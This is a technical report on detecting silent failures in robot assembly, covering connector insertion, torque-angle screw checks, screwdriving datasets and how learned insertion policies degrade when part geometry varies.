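# Detecting silent failures in learned robot assembly when parts vary

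## What a silent assembly failure is

A silent failure in robot assembly is an assembly that passes the automatic test at its work station but does not meet its specification. For example, a robot arm pushes a plug into a socket on a vehicle module. The arm reaches its end position, the force at the wrist stays within the permitted range, and the station logs a pass. But the plastic clip that should have snapped behind an edge in the socket stopped a fraction of a millimetre short. The metal contacts touch, so a quick electrical test would also pass. Only friction holds the plug in, though, and vibration or a tug on the cable can work it loose.

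A silent failure can happen even when nothing is broken. Suppose the socket sits half a millimetre deeper in its housing than it did in the parts engineers used to set up the station. The arm still travels the usual distance, which is now half a millimetre too short, and the force from the plug rubbing and the clip bending is still in the usual range.

Car recalls illustrate the later consequences of such joints, though people, not robots, made these connections. ClubAlfa's *Ram recalls over 12,000 pickups in the U.S. over potential lighting failure* reports that workers at a headlamp supplier may not have pushed some terminals fully into their connectors, so that lights flicker or go out and then recover. Fox Business' *Volkswagen recalls nearly 50,000 vehicles over serious engine fire risk* (2026) covers 48,165 U.S. Jettas with a ground wire that may not be properly connected; regulators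 expected to find the defect in fewer than 1% of them. In ClubAlfa's *Ram issues recall for five pickups over wiring issue* (2026), the manufacturer used factory records to single out five trucks, all of which it estimated had a poorly secured side-airbag connection. Without a record that separates good joints from bad, a manufacturer has to open up thousands of sound products to find a few bad ones.

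### Learned policies and station checks

A conventional assembly robot follows a program in which an engineer has set the waypoints, speeds and force limits. A learned policy replaces some or all of that program. It is a controller, usually a neural network, that learns from demonstrations or trial and error to map observations, such as camera images, joint positions and forces, to robot actions.

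In imitation learning, a person steers the robot arm through the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's command at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to the recorded command. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, credits large-scale training of this kind with the most compelling results in robot manipulation so far. One weakness for assembly is that the demonstrator may hear the clip click, but the sound is missing from the data if the robot has no microphone.

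In reinforcement learning, the robot tries an action, a reward function scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. *Benchmarking Off-The-Shelf Solutions to Robotic Assembly Tasks* (Lian, Kelch and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that trained a peg-in-hole policy this way from joint sensing and force-torque readings, and other work that first learned the reward from demonstrations and then trained on peg and USB insertion. The reward needs some test of success, and if that test accepts a half-seated plug, training will reinforce the motions that leave it half-seated.

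A learned policy is trained on particular parts. A nominal part has the same shape, surface and material as those parts, and the policy's behaviour is less certain on any other part. Vision-language-action models are learned policies that take images and a written instruction as input. Agia describes them as still highly sensitive to changes in an object's geometry, pose and appearance.

A policy finishing its motion is weak evidence that it succeeded. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from failure, describes a policy that missed its grasp on a bowl and then moved the empty gripper along the route to the plate. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a general vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) controlled the arm and marked the task complete too early in 25 episodes. Neither test took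 place at an assembly station, and in both the error was obvious to an outside judge.

In a factory, the first external check on an assembly is the station check, an automatic test at the work station that decides whether the assembly is good. It usually compares a few measurements with limits, such as torque and angle for a screw or force and travel for a plug. Lian and colleagues tested a commercial force-control routine, with no learning in it, that shows how indirect such a test can be. The robot moves the peg towards the board until the force passes a threshold, then searches in a spiral while keeping the pressure constant. It stops and treats the peg as inserted once it has moved far enough along the direction of the hole. On the DSUB connector, which has rows of pins inside a D-shaped shell, the pins often latched while the plug and socket were misaligned.

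An operator inspected each assembly afterwards, so the researchers did not rely on the routine's own result. The inspection established the true outcome, which is whether the assembly meets its specification, determined independently of the station check. JCGM (2012), a guide from a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, sets the demanding standard of a separate measurement with much smaller uncertainty than the check's. For a connector, a mechanical test may be enough. *Compliant finray-effect gripper for high-speed robotic assembly of electrical components* (2023) gives a push-pull-push of the cable as an example of a test after mating, and notes that the securing feature, a clip or a lever, affects how one validates the joint.

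### Where the silent failure sits

Two check results and two true outcomes make four combinations.

| | True outcome good | True outcome bad |
|---|---|---|
| Check result: pass | Correct pass | Silent failure |
| Check result: fail | False alarm: a good assembly rejected | Caught failure |

JCGM calls a silent failure a "false acceptance" or a "false positive". People who build failure detectors use "false positive" for the opposite error, a good assembly that the detector flags. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026), a study of scripted robots in simulation, uses "false success" for an episode that the robot wrongly logs as a success. In computing, "silent failure" can also mean that a system has stopped producing any output, whereas the station in the connector example produces a wrong output.

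JCGM's analysis assumes that the check measures the specified property itself, with some error. Mistakes then occur mostly near the limits, so a manufacturer can let fewer bad items through by narrowing the acceptance range, though this also rejects more good ones. This often works less well at connector stations, where the specification concerns the clip but the check measures force and travel. A half-seated plug can produce a force in the middle of the accepted range, and then no sensible tightening of the limits will exclude it.

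In a visible failure, the robot drops the part, the plug jams until the force limit stops the arm, or the cycle runs past its time limit. Bedi writes that a stalled joint or a violent jerk leaves an obvious trace, while a peg that looks seated but is not may leave almost none. Much of the published work on how learned policies fail covers visible failures. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) had eight robotics experts watch recordings of a robot and sorted its failures into ten categories, including collision, failed grasp and abrupt halt. Because the categories came from video, they cover only failures a viewer could see, and a fastening clip that had not engaged would probably have counted as a success.

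A silent failure is also different from a fault in the robot, such as a worn gearbox, a loose gripper finger, or a force sensor that reads a few newtons too low. Such a fault may cause a silent failure, but a healthy robot that runs its policy exactly as trained can produce one too, and a robot with a worn joint may produce good assemblies for months. Diagnostics of the robot's own condition therefore can't establish whether the clip was assembled correctly.

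A semantic failure is an error in the result, such as a wrong or unseated part, while the motion and signals look normal. Robot-learning researchers often classify failures differently. *I-FailSense* (2025) defines a semantic misalignment as behaviour that does not match the written instruction, and contrasts it with a control error such as an incomplete grasp. The paper treats them separately because an observer can often detect a control error just by seeing that the gripper is empty, whereas detecting a misalignment requires comparing the instruction with what the robot did over time. *Spa-Bench* (2026), which tests policies on real robots, further distinguishes a wholly wrong object from the wrong instance of the right category. In a factory, a wrong instance would be a connector from the correct family with the wrong seal.

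An unseated plug would probably count as a control error under the *I-FailSense* division. *Guardian* (2025) has a category that fits it better, in which the robot handles the correct object but leaves it in the wrong state or place. This report counts an unseated plug with an ordinary force curve as a semantic failure because its signals look normal, which is what matters for detection.

"Semantic" describes the type of error, while "silent" means that the check missed it. Using the wrong connector is a semantic failure, but it is not silent if a barcode scan rejects the part. A failure can also be silent without being semantic, as when a loose force limit passes an assembly whose force curve was plainly abnormal.

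### How parts vary

Differences in dimension change the clearance between plug and socket, or the depth at which the clip engages. When Lian and colleagues inserted pegs by position control alone, the placement error that a round peg could tolerate depended on manufacturing precision, not on the peg's diameter.

Surface condition and friction change the force needed to move a part the same distance. A burr or a rougher moulding can increase that force, and wear can reduce it. In the same experiments, insertion became so much easier with repeated attempts that the researchers validated their results on a second board. Tiny bumps from manufacture or wear also interfered with the spiral search, which relies on a raised edge to catch the peg and could register a bump as the hole.

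Stiffness determines how far the parts deform under load. Lian and colleagues found that a waterproof connector tolerated large placement errors, which they attributed to its rounded socket edges and slight deformation. Deformation can also hide incomplete insertion. If the housing bends back by 0.3 millimetres under the push, the arm's recorded travel overstates the insertion depth by 0.3 millimetres. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) describes a related problem in pushing several terminals into a housing at once, though it covers the mechanics and not learned control. The terminals engage fully only above a threshold force, and the rebound from that force can push the whole set backwards unless something holds it. A check that read travel only at the peak of the push would miss this backward movement.

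A silent failure can also involve a wrong or missing part, such as a similar connector used in place of the right one or a seal that was never fitted to the plug. The resulting assembly differs in kind from a correct one, but the forces may hardly change.

This variation can lie within the drawing's limits or outside them, and the two cases call for different remedies. In an invented example, a plug is 10.00 millimetres wide and its socket opening is 10.10, each with a tolerance of plus or minus 0.05, so the nominal clearance is 0.10 millimetres. The clearance can range from zero, with the widest permitted plug in the narrowest permitted socket, to 0.20, with the narrowest plug in the widest socket. All these parts conform to their drawings, so they can't be returned to the supplier, and the assembly process has to handle them. A plug 10.08 millimetres wide is defective, and inspection of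 incoming goods can remove it. If a policy's training parts all came from one batch, with clearances close to 0.10, they may have covered very little of the permitted range, so a part that is unfamiliar to the policy is not necessarily defective.

### Measuring what gets through

Recall is the share of bad assemblies that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good assemblies that it flags. The detector can be a station check or a runtime monitor, which watches a policy while it runs and raises an alarm. Agia reports a true positive rate, which is recall, and a true negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Agia counts a warning at any point in a failed run as a true positive.

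Many detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates bad assemblies from good ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad assembly scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance. For example, if two bad assemblies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one bad and one good assembly. The bad one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUROC does not depend on how rare bad assemblies are, it is convenient for comparing detectors but does not help predict how many alarms a factory would have to handle.

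The escape rate is the share of all assemblies that are bad and pass every check. With a single check it follows from two numbers:

escape rate = share of bad assemblies × (1 − recall)

If 2% of 10,000 assemblies are bad, a check with 90% recall catches 180 of the 200 bad ones and lets 20 escape. The escape rate is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 2,000 per million assemblies.

The same recall can go with a very different escape rate. JCGM, which calls the escape rate "global consumer's risk", gives an example of 100 precision resistors, 10 of them out of tolerance. The inspection rejects nine of those 10 and passes one, so recall is again 90%. But the escape rate is 1%, or 10,000 per million, because the process makes bad items five times as often. The inspection also rejects 7 of the 90 good resistors, a false-alarm rate of nearly 8%.

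Catching the remaining failures with a second detector after the check is harder than the detector's recall suggests. If the check in the first example raises no false alarms, 9,820 assemblies pass it, and 20 of those are bad. A second detector that flags half of the 20 and only 1% of the 9,800 good ones raises 108 alarms, of which 98 are false. Now suppose the second detector also catches 180 of the original 200 bad assemblies. If it misses the same 20 as the check, the escape rate stays at 2,000 per million, but if it only misses assemblies that the check caught, no bad assemblies escape. Recall over all failures is the same in both cases, so the second detector should be judged by its recall on bad assemblies that passed the station check.

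## Screws that reach the right torque in a bad joint

A screw stretches slightly as it tightens, which presses the parts together. The pressing force is called the clamp load, and without enough of it the joint can slip or work loose. Measuring clamp load directly takes special equipment such as a strain-gauge sensor. *A Survey of Automated Threaded Fastening* (Jia, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in practice, assemblers measure the torque on the screw and calculate the clamp load from it. A screw station therefore checks the joint indirectly, as a connector station does.

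The data in this section come from conventional automation or, in one case, from workers with handheld tools. No learned policy drove the screws, so the data can't show how often such a policy would tilt a screw or pick up the wrong one. They do show which bad joints a torque-and-angle check can detect, because that depends on the joint, the sensor and the limits, not on who or what drives the screw.

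### The torque-angle curve

The usual record of a tightening is a curve of torque against the screw's rotation angle. For a machine screw, which goes into a hole that already has a thread, the curve starts low and uneven while the first threads engage. During rundown, as the screw turns into the hole, the curve stays low and almost flat because the tool only has to overcome thread friction.

The curve bends upwards when the head touches the part. In this short section, which Jia and colleagues call the snug zone, the tool draws the parts together and flattens small bumps on their surfaces. During final tightening, the curve is a steep straight line because the screw is stretching elastically, and each further degree of rotation adds the same amount of torque and clamp load. Beyond that, the curve levels off as the screw begins to stretch permanently. Some safety-critical joints, such as those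 in car brakes, need tightening that far, but many tools stop at a target torque on the straight section.

A self-tapping screw makes its own thread, so torque can peak before the head lands. In the thread-forming case that Jia and colleagues describe, torque climbs as the tip shapes the thread, peaks when the tapered end breaks through the far side of the hole, then drops and stays lower until the head lands.

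West and Deuse (2025), in *PyScrew*, a public collection of screwdriving data, describe a station that used such a curve to check each screw as it joined the plastic housing halves of a motor control unit for electric vehicles. The tool turns the screw slowly through the first 100 degrees to find the hole, then quickly to 1,400 degrees while the screw forms the thread. Torque is limited to 1.2 newton metres (N m) in both phases. The tool then slows down and turns the screw until the torque reaches 1.1 N m, and the screw head lands during this phase. Finally, the tool turns slowly, at 40 revolutions per minute, to a target of 1.4 N m. The station passes the screw if the final torque is between 1.2 and 1.6 N m, the total rotation is no more than 2,000 degrees, and the slope of the curve fits the expected pattern in each phase.

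### From torque to clamp load

On the straight part of the curve, Jia and colleagues relate torque to clamp load by

T = K d F

where T is the torque, d the nominal diameter of the screw, F the clamp load and K a number that depends on friction and on the shape of the thread. Rearranging gives F = T / (K d). For a 6 mm screw at 10 N m, three illustrative values of K give:

| Friction factor K | Calculation | Clamp load |
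|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10 / (0.12 × 0.006) | 13.9 kN |
| 0.20 | 10 / (0.20 × 0.006) | 8.3 kN |
| 0.30 | 10 / (0.30 × 0.006) | 5.6 kN |

The torque reading is the same in all three cases, yet the clamp load varies by a factor of 2.5.

The survey breaks K into three terms:

K = p / (2πd) + μt rt / (d cos α) + μn rn / d

The first term is the torque that stretches the screw, and it depends on the pitch p, the distance the screw advances in one turn. The second is the torque needed to overcome friction in the thread, with friction coefficient μt, effective radius rt and flank angle α. The third is the torque needed to overcome friction under the head, with friction coefficient μn and effective radius rn.

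For a 6 mm screw with a pitch of 1 mm, the first term is about 0.027. Suppose the effective radii are 2.7 mm in the thread and 4.2 mm under the head, the flank angle is 30 degrees, and both surfaces have the same friction coefficient μ. Then K is roughly 0.027 + 1.2μ, and the three values in the table correspond to coefficients of about 0.08, 0.14 and 0.22. In the middle case, 13% of the torque stretches the screw. Jia and colleagues give a typical figure of 10%, measured as a share of the energy.

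In one comparison in their survey, a rough joint without oil had 40% less tension than a well-oiled one at the same torque, which matches the drop from the first row of the table to the second. More generally, they say clamp load can be off by up to 50% when only torque is controlled.

The equation also leaves out the torque needed to turn the screw in its thread before it clamps anything. With self-tapping screws, this can be a large share of the total. In an invented example with a target of 1.4 N m, turning the screw takes 0.4 N m in a normal housing, which leaves 1.0 N m for clamping. If a narrower hole raises the turning torque to 0.7 N m, only 0.7 N m is left, and the clamp load falls by 30% with no change in the final torque reading.

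The angle the screw turns through provides some of the missing information. On the straight part of the curve, clamp load is proportional to rotation, measured from the point where the line would reach zero torque if extended downwards. Suppose the joint with K = 0.20 turns 30 degrees from that point to reach 10 N m. The slippery joint then turns 50 degrees, because it builds up more clamp load before reaching the target torque, and the rough one turns only 20. A station that accepts 25 to 40 degrees would reject both.

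*Back to the basics*, a guide from the tool maker Atlas Copco, distinguishes two uses of this angle. In angle monitoring, the tool stops at the target torque and the station checks that the angle is within limits. In angle control, the tool reaches a threshold torque and then turns the screw by a further set angle. According to Jia and colleagues, clamp load scatters as much with angle monitoring as with torque control, though monitoring can reveal a change in friction. Angle control can reduce the scatter to about ±15%.

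Even angle monitoring relies on the joint having its usual stiffness. If the rough joint is also a third less stiff, the screw must turn 30 degrees instead of 20 to reach the same clamp load. It then reaches the right torque at the right angle with a clamp load of 5.6 kN instead of 8.3 kN, and passes both limits. A rougher surface under the head and a softer housing could produce this combination even if each part met its drawing.

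### What faults do to the curve

A screw is cross-threaded when it enters at a tilt, so that its thread engages different turns of the hole's thread on opposite sides. This becomes possible at a tilt of roughly 5 degrees for a 6 mm screw with a 1 mm pitch, according to a formula in the survey. The screw binds before its head lands. Cheng, Jia and Mason's 2019 study of very small screws, *Data-Efficient Process Monitoring and Failure Detection for Robust Robotic Screwdriving*, models the result as a final rise in torque with a much lower slope than normal and a head that stands above the surface. The torque may still reach its target, so a final-torque limit can pass the joint, but the screw makes fewer turns than normal because the torque rises early.

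When a thread strips, the material in the hole shears and the torque drops. If the torque never reaches the target, the torque limit catches the fault. A partly damaged thread may still reach the target torque, but only after the screw has turned too far, which an angle window can catch. If the thread holds until the tool stops and then gives way, the torque curve looks normal and the joint passes both checks.

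Without its washer, a screw has to go deeper before the head lands. If the washer is 1.6 mm thick and the pitch is 1 mm, the head lands 1.6 turns, or 576 degrees, late. The final rise in torque may still look normal. An angle window can detect the missing washer only if it measures rotation from the start of the thread, because the rotation after the head lands hardly changes.

If a screw is 2 mm too short, its head reaches the part two turns early and it engages fewer threads, but it can still finish with a normal rise in torque. A screw that is too long for a blind hole may hit the bottom before its head reaches the part. The torque then rises sharply, and the tool stops at the target torque with no clamp load between the parts.

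The table sets out what each limit would do, judging from these mechanics and not from measured pass rates.

| Fault | Final-torque limit | Window on turns until the head lands | Window on degrees from there to final torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-threaded screw | Can pass | Catches an early rise | Can catch the low slope |
| Stripped thread | Catches it if the torque stays below target | Usually passes | Can catch a slow rise |
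| Missing washer | Passes | Catches a late landing | Usually passes |
| Screw too short | Usually passes | Catches an early landing | Usually passes |
| Screw too long, tip on the bottom | Passes | Catches it if the hole has enough spare depth | Can catch the steep slope |
| High friction under the head | Passes | Passes | Catches it unless the joint is also softer |

Two faults can also cancel out. A screw that is 2 mm too short, used without its 1.6 mm washer, seats only 0.4 mm early. With a 1 mm pitch, that is 144 degrees of rotation, so a check that allows half a turn either side of normal would pass it. The torque and the final rise could also be normal.

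Atlas Copco's guide describes angle monitoring as a way to catch cross-threading, stripped fasteners and screws tightened twice. This is a vendor's claim without test data, but it is plausible where the fault shifts the angle by more than it normally varies among good parts.

Some controllers have a separate check for damaged threads. On a machine screw, a fall in torque during tightening may mean that the thread has given way, but on a self-tapping screw it can occur in a good assembly. Atlas Copco warns in a support note for its tools, *Incorrect trigger on damaged thread error*, that the check can raise false errors on some self-threading joints because torque decreases between the end of thread forming and the head landing. It recommends disabling the check for these joints. This stops the false alarms, but the plant then has to rely on its other limits to detect threads that really are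 damaged.

### The PyScrew experiments

PyScrew contains over 34,000 operations from the motor-control station, which West and Deuse ran in a laboratory after it left production. All use the same type of thread-forming screw in plastic housings. The controller recorded torque, angle and slope 833 times a second, along with the station's pass or fail result.

| Dataset | Operations | What varied | Share the station rejected |
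|---|---|---|---|
| s01 | 5,000 | Thread wear from repeated use | 18.22% |
| s02 | 12,500 | Surface friction | 23.90% |
| s03 | 1,700 | Assembly faults, first series | 37.24% |
| s04 | 5,000 | Assembly faults, second series | 13.86% |
| s05 | 2,400 | Moulding of the upper housing | 0.12% |
| s06 | 7,482 | Moulding of the lower housing | 2.78% |

For the thread-wear set, the researchers drove screws 25 times into each of the two holes in 100 housings and introduced no other fault. The station's reject rate rose almost steadily with use and reached 41% on the last cycle, so about 118 of the 200 final tightenings passed in holes that had already taken a screw 24 times. The data record, *Industrial screw driving dataset collection* (2025), lists a correction to the count of previous uses, which an error had set to zero for every run in the first three sets until July 2025. Anyone relying on that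 column before then would have missed the wear.

In the friction set, the researchers wetted, oiled, sanded, glued or chipped the surfaces, or used worn upper housings. Reject rates ran from 9.08% with the worn housings to 60.96% with oil. They also reused the housings in this set 25 times, so wear probably accounts for some of the rejects.

The first series of assembly faults covers added washers, shortened screws, deformed threads, drilled-out holes and misalignment. The washers were plastic and reduced the insertion depth, so these tests don't directly show what happens when a required washer is missing.

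The second series best shows what a station lets through. The researchers alternated five normal runs with five altered ones, which gives about 2,400 altered runs across 24 fault conditions. The station rejected about 693 runs in total. Even if all of those were altered runs, at least 1,707 altered runs, or 71%, passed.

This does not mean that 71% were silent failures, because some alterations were mild, such as a tool speed 10% higher or a target torque of 1.3 N m, within the accepted range. PyScrew also has no clamp-load measurements, so the true outcome of an altered run that passed is unknown, and an escape rate cannot be calculated from the data.

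The moulding experiments have the same limitation. The station rejected only about three of the 2,400 screws in the upper-housing set, although some housings consisted entirely of reground plastic. West and Deuse note that the changes may still have affected joint quality. In the lower housing, the station rejected 45 of 104 screws (43.27%) when the glass-fibre content was cut from 30% to 10%. The other 59 passed in the same weakened material, and without a clamp-load or strength test there is no way to tell whether those joints were sound.

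### Detectors trained on the curves

West and Deuse tried eight methods on the thread-wear set in *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection* (2024). The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had a recall of 95.67%, and 99.04% of its alarms were correct according to the data's labels.

However, those labels came from the station's own control unit, so the random forest had learned to reproduce the station's check. A perfect copy of that check would have zero recall on silent failures, because it would flag none of the screws that the station passed.

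In the same study, DBSCAN, a clustering method that did not train on the labels, found 99.26% of the screws the station rejected. About a quarter of its alarms were for screws the station had passed. The study counts these as false alarms, but some could have been bad joints. Measuring their clamp load would have tested this better than comparing them with the station's result.

A later study by West and Deuse (2025), *Multi-Class Error Detection in Industrial Screw Driving Operations Using Machine Learning*, avoids this circularity. It uses the second series of assembly faults and labels each run by whether the researchers had altered it, regardless of the station's result. It reports F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. An F1 of 1 means no missed faults and no false alarms.

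The researchers first compared 50 altered runs of each type with 50 normal ones. The best method scored above 0.90 for most fault types, and several methods scored above 0.95 for glue on the screw tip, a metal ring under the head and a plastic pin in the hole. The station had passed most of the altered runs, so these scores suggest that the curves often contain fault evidence that the station's limits don't use.

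The researchers then made faults rarer, with 50 altered runs against roughly 1,250 normal ones. Scores for the three easy faults stayed above 0.85. If precision and recall are both 0.85, the detector finds about 42 of the 50 altered runs and raises false alarms on seven or eight normal runs, or about 0.6% of them. On a line with one bad screw in a thousand, the same detector would raise about seven false alarms for every bad screw it caught.

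Scores for the deformed thread dropped sharply in this harder test, and every method did poorly on moisture in both tests. West and Deuse suggest that such faults may need sensors other than torque and angle. The low moisture scores do not show that the wet joints were bad, because some may have been sound despite the water on their surface. The data also come from a single week in a laboratory, so they contain little of the tool wear and batch variation that a factory detector would have to tolerate.

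### Labels from video and expert judgement

Earlier robotic experiments had a more independent source of labels. For *Data-driven Classification of Screwdriving Operations* (2016), Aronson, Bhatia and colleagues recorded force, torque, motor signals and video from 1,862 runs, and labelled the stages and result of each by hand. The robot in the 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues also had a high-speed camera, whose video served as the reference. Its software used a hidden Markov model to estimate the current stage from the sensor readings, then applied rules to predict the result. Before predicting success, it checked how far the screw had gone in, the final torque and the slope.

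With accurate alignment, the system predicted 98.48% of results correctly for its original screw type. When the researchers added position errors of up to 40% of the screw's diameter and tilts of up to 6 degrees, accuracy fell to 84.85%. They note that industry wants 99.9%, but that factory operations are more repeatable than their test. A learned policy that aligns screws less consistently than a fixed machine would lose some of that advantage. The video can show a screw head that sits above the surface, but not a seated screw with too little clamp load.

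Robotic screwdriving data often contain faults that are easier to define than a bad joint in which the screw reaches the right torque. *Detecting Faults during Automatic Screwdriving* (2021) introduced recordings from a robot arm with a commercial screwdriver. West and Deuse list 625 of the 2,045 runs as abnormal, with faults consisting of missing screws, damaged threads and extra components.

The 2018 survey found that most machine-learning methods recognised about 90% or more of the fault types tested, and that this was too low for production. Suppliers still mostly stored the curve of a good tightening and compared new curves with it. Van Dijk (2026), a Ford specialist, writes in *Machine Learning Detects Fastening Errors* that torque and angle measurement "can't catch every fault", and that a fault may lie within the specified limits.

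Ford asked three fastening experts to label 5,000 tightenings from engine assembly. The screen showed 12 curves at a time, and each curve counted as normal unless an expert marked it. The experts labeled about 1,000 curves in half an hour, or less than two seconds per curve. They judged under 1% to be true anomalies. They also marked unusual curves that needed no action, and test engineers often disagreed about the labels.

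The best detector learned the range of normal curves from 400 examples and flagged anything outside it. On data from a handheld tool, its F-score was only 0.55 because it flagged harmless oddities as anomalies. On data from an automated process, it found all the true anomalies. But the experts who labelled the test data judged the curves, not the joints, so they would have labelled a screw with a normal curve and too little clamp load as good.

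## Insertion policies tested on deliberately altered part shapes

The screwdriving data came mostly from stations with a real check but no learned policy. In experiments on learned insertion, researchers have deliberately altered the parts and counted how often a policy still succeeds, but they had no station check to pass or reject each result. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why a policy makes bad joints from unfamiliar parts than of how those joints pass a check.

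### Why a policy trained on nominal parts errs on others

With a squared error, the average that imitation learning minimises is

loss = (1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where N is the number of recorded moments, oᵢ the observation at moment i, aᵢ the command the person gave, and π(oᵢ) the policy's output. Every term in the sum comes from a part that someone used in a demonstration. If all the demonstrations used one plug, a network that handles a wider plug well can have the same loss as one that handles it badly, so training has no basis for choosing between them.

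Including a few other parts in the training data may not help much. Suppose 95 of 100 demonstrations use a socket that needs a 20.0 mm push, five use one that needs 20.5 mm, and the policy's sensors can't distinguish the two. The output with the lowest squared error is the average, 20.025 mm, which is almost half a millimetre short in every deeper socket. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness because it maximises average reward over the training runs, and a part that appears in 5% of them has little effect on that average.

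More demonstrations of the deep socket would shift the average, but the policy would still push to the same depth in both sockets. It needs an observation that differs between them. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a state-based policy on a USB plug. The policy receives 24 numbers: seven joint positions, seven for the gripper's position and orientation, seven for the target's, and three for the remaining distance. These inputs include neither the plug's shape nor any force. A plug with a thicker body gives the same readings as a normal one until contact changes how the arm moves. The network has a memory, so it could in principle infer something from a blocked movement, but training on a single plug gives it little practice at telling plugs apart.

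*From Reach to Insert* (2026), a paper on insertion with a clearance of 0.05 mm, explains that policies trained purely by imitation often fail to learn how to recover, and that errors add up during contact, carrying the policy into situations that its training data don't cover. A slightly wide plug may cause only a small deflection at first, but the policy must then choose its next command in a state that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

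### A cue that stopped working

A policy may also rely on something that just happened to accompany success in training. In *AugInsert*, Diaz, Imdieke and colleagues (2024) built a simulated peg-in-hole task in which two robot arms each held one part. A person steered the arm holding the peg through 50 demonstrations while the other arm pressed the part with the hole against the peg. Every demonstration used the same key-shaped peg and hole, in the same cube-shaped bodies and with the same grip. The policy received images from a camera on each wrist, the last 32 force and torque readings, and the positions and orientations of both grippers.

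On parts like these, the policy succeeded in 98.7% of attempts, averaged over six training runs. The researchers then varied the outline of the peg and hole, the bodies around them, the grip, the appearance of the scene, the camera position and the sensor noise. Changing the grip lowered success the most, to 8.7% when the parts were shifted by up to 1.7 cm and rotated in the grippers.

On two real arms, the policy struggled even when the researchers shifted the parts without rotating them. Diaz and colleagues suspect that it had learned to line up the grippers rather than the parts. In every demonstration, aligned grippers meant aligned parts, so the policy could rely on the grippers without making mistakes in training. But if a part sits one centimetre off-centre in its gripper, aligning the grippers leaves the peg one centimetre from the hole.

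On the real arms, a version of the policy without the gripper positions did better in every condition, which supports this suspicion. But this result came from a single training run with 20 trials per condition, and the researchers explain it differently. They think the range of positions in training was too narrow for the policy to learn much from them. In simulation, the gripper positions seemed useful.

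A factory gripper that locates a connector housing by its outer wall relies on a similar cue. If moulding variation moves the wall by 0.2 mm relative to the socket, a policy that aligns the wall will miss the socket by 0.2 mm, even if the wall and socket are each the right size.

The tests with other peg outlines are less informative about connectors because the peg and hole had a tolerance of 5 mm, 50 times the nominal clearance of the 10 mm plug in the earlier tolerance example. With that much room, an inaccurate motion can still succeed.

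To make the policy more robust, Diaz and colleagues also replayed each demonstration six times with other grips, bodies and peg outlines, keeping the person's commands but recording new sensor readings. Training on these replays greatly reduced the losses on unseen grips and shapes. Varying only the scene's appearance and the sensor noise did little for unseen grips.

Replay works only if the old motion still makes a good joint. In a socket half a millimetre deeper than normal, replaying the usual push would leave the plug unseated, and the policy would then be trained on this failure as if it were an expert demonstration. *ShapeGen* (2026) describes a related problem with mugs and kettles, where the same trajectory no longer aligns the parts that matter once the shape has changed. It generates examples that still work on the new shape, and policies trained with them performed better on unseen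 mugs and kettles.

In the *AugInsert* simulations, a run failed if it reached the time limit or exceeded 100 newtons of force or 6 newton metres of torque. A station with the same limits would have caught all of these failures. A run counted as a success if the peg and hole came within set distances of each other, and the study did not test the joint further, so any silent failures would be among the successes.

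### Replaying the trained motion

Some policies largely repeat a motion from training, even when it no longer suits the scene. Evidence for this comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for vision-language-action models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start. They made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to 0% under some of these changes.

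In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the policy grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper moved to the usual place and closed on nothing. When the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the policy still reached for the salad dressing, with nearly the same motion.

In the soup example, the robot grasps an object and moves normally but has the wrong item. This is closer to the earlier example of a connector with the wrong seal than to a gripper closing on air, which is a visible failure.

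Zhou and colleagues also changed the colour, texture and size of objects. Some models still performed fairly well, which the researchers attribute largely to overfitting. A memorised grasp can succeed on a slightly larger bottle because the gripper still opens wide enough. A plug with a clearance of 0.1 mm tolerates much less error in a memorised motion.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more models on seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest, succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks, 77.1% when the layout of objects changed, and only 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Several models could ignore extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object moved, which suggests they had learned where it usually stood.

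Fei and colleagues also named a different target in the instruction while leaving the scene unchanged. Success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to carry out the original task. The researchers never altered the target object, so their benchmark doesn't measure how part variation affects the policies. It does show that a policy can produce a competent motion that depends only weakly on the scene in front of it.

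In further tests on OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes consistently reduced success more than they would have if their effects were independent. For example, two changes that each reduce success to 80% of its original value would together reduce it to 64% if their effects were independent. The changes tested were mostly visual, so the results aren't evidence of how tolerances combine. But real parts vary in several dimensions at once, and tests that alter one dimension at a time could overestimate a policy's success.

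Training on more varied scenes helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues added more than 20,000 successful trajectories to the training data, which raised overall success on the altered tasks from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera position changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm's starting pose changed.

Newer policies do better on this benchmark, with a smaller gap between the original and altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the originals and 87.8% on the altered tasks, although changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements remain difficult. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without extra training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones.

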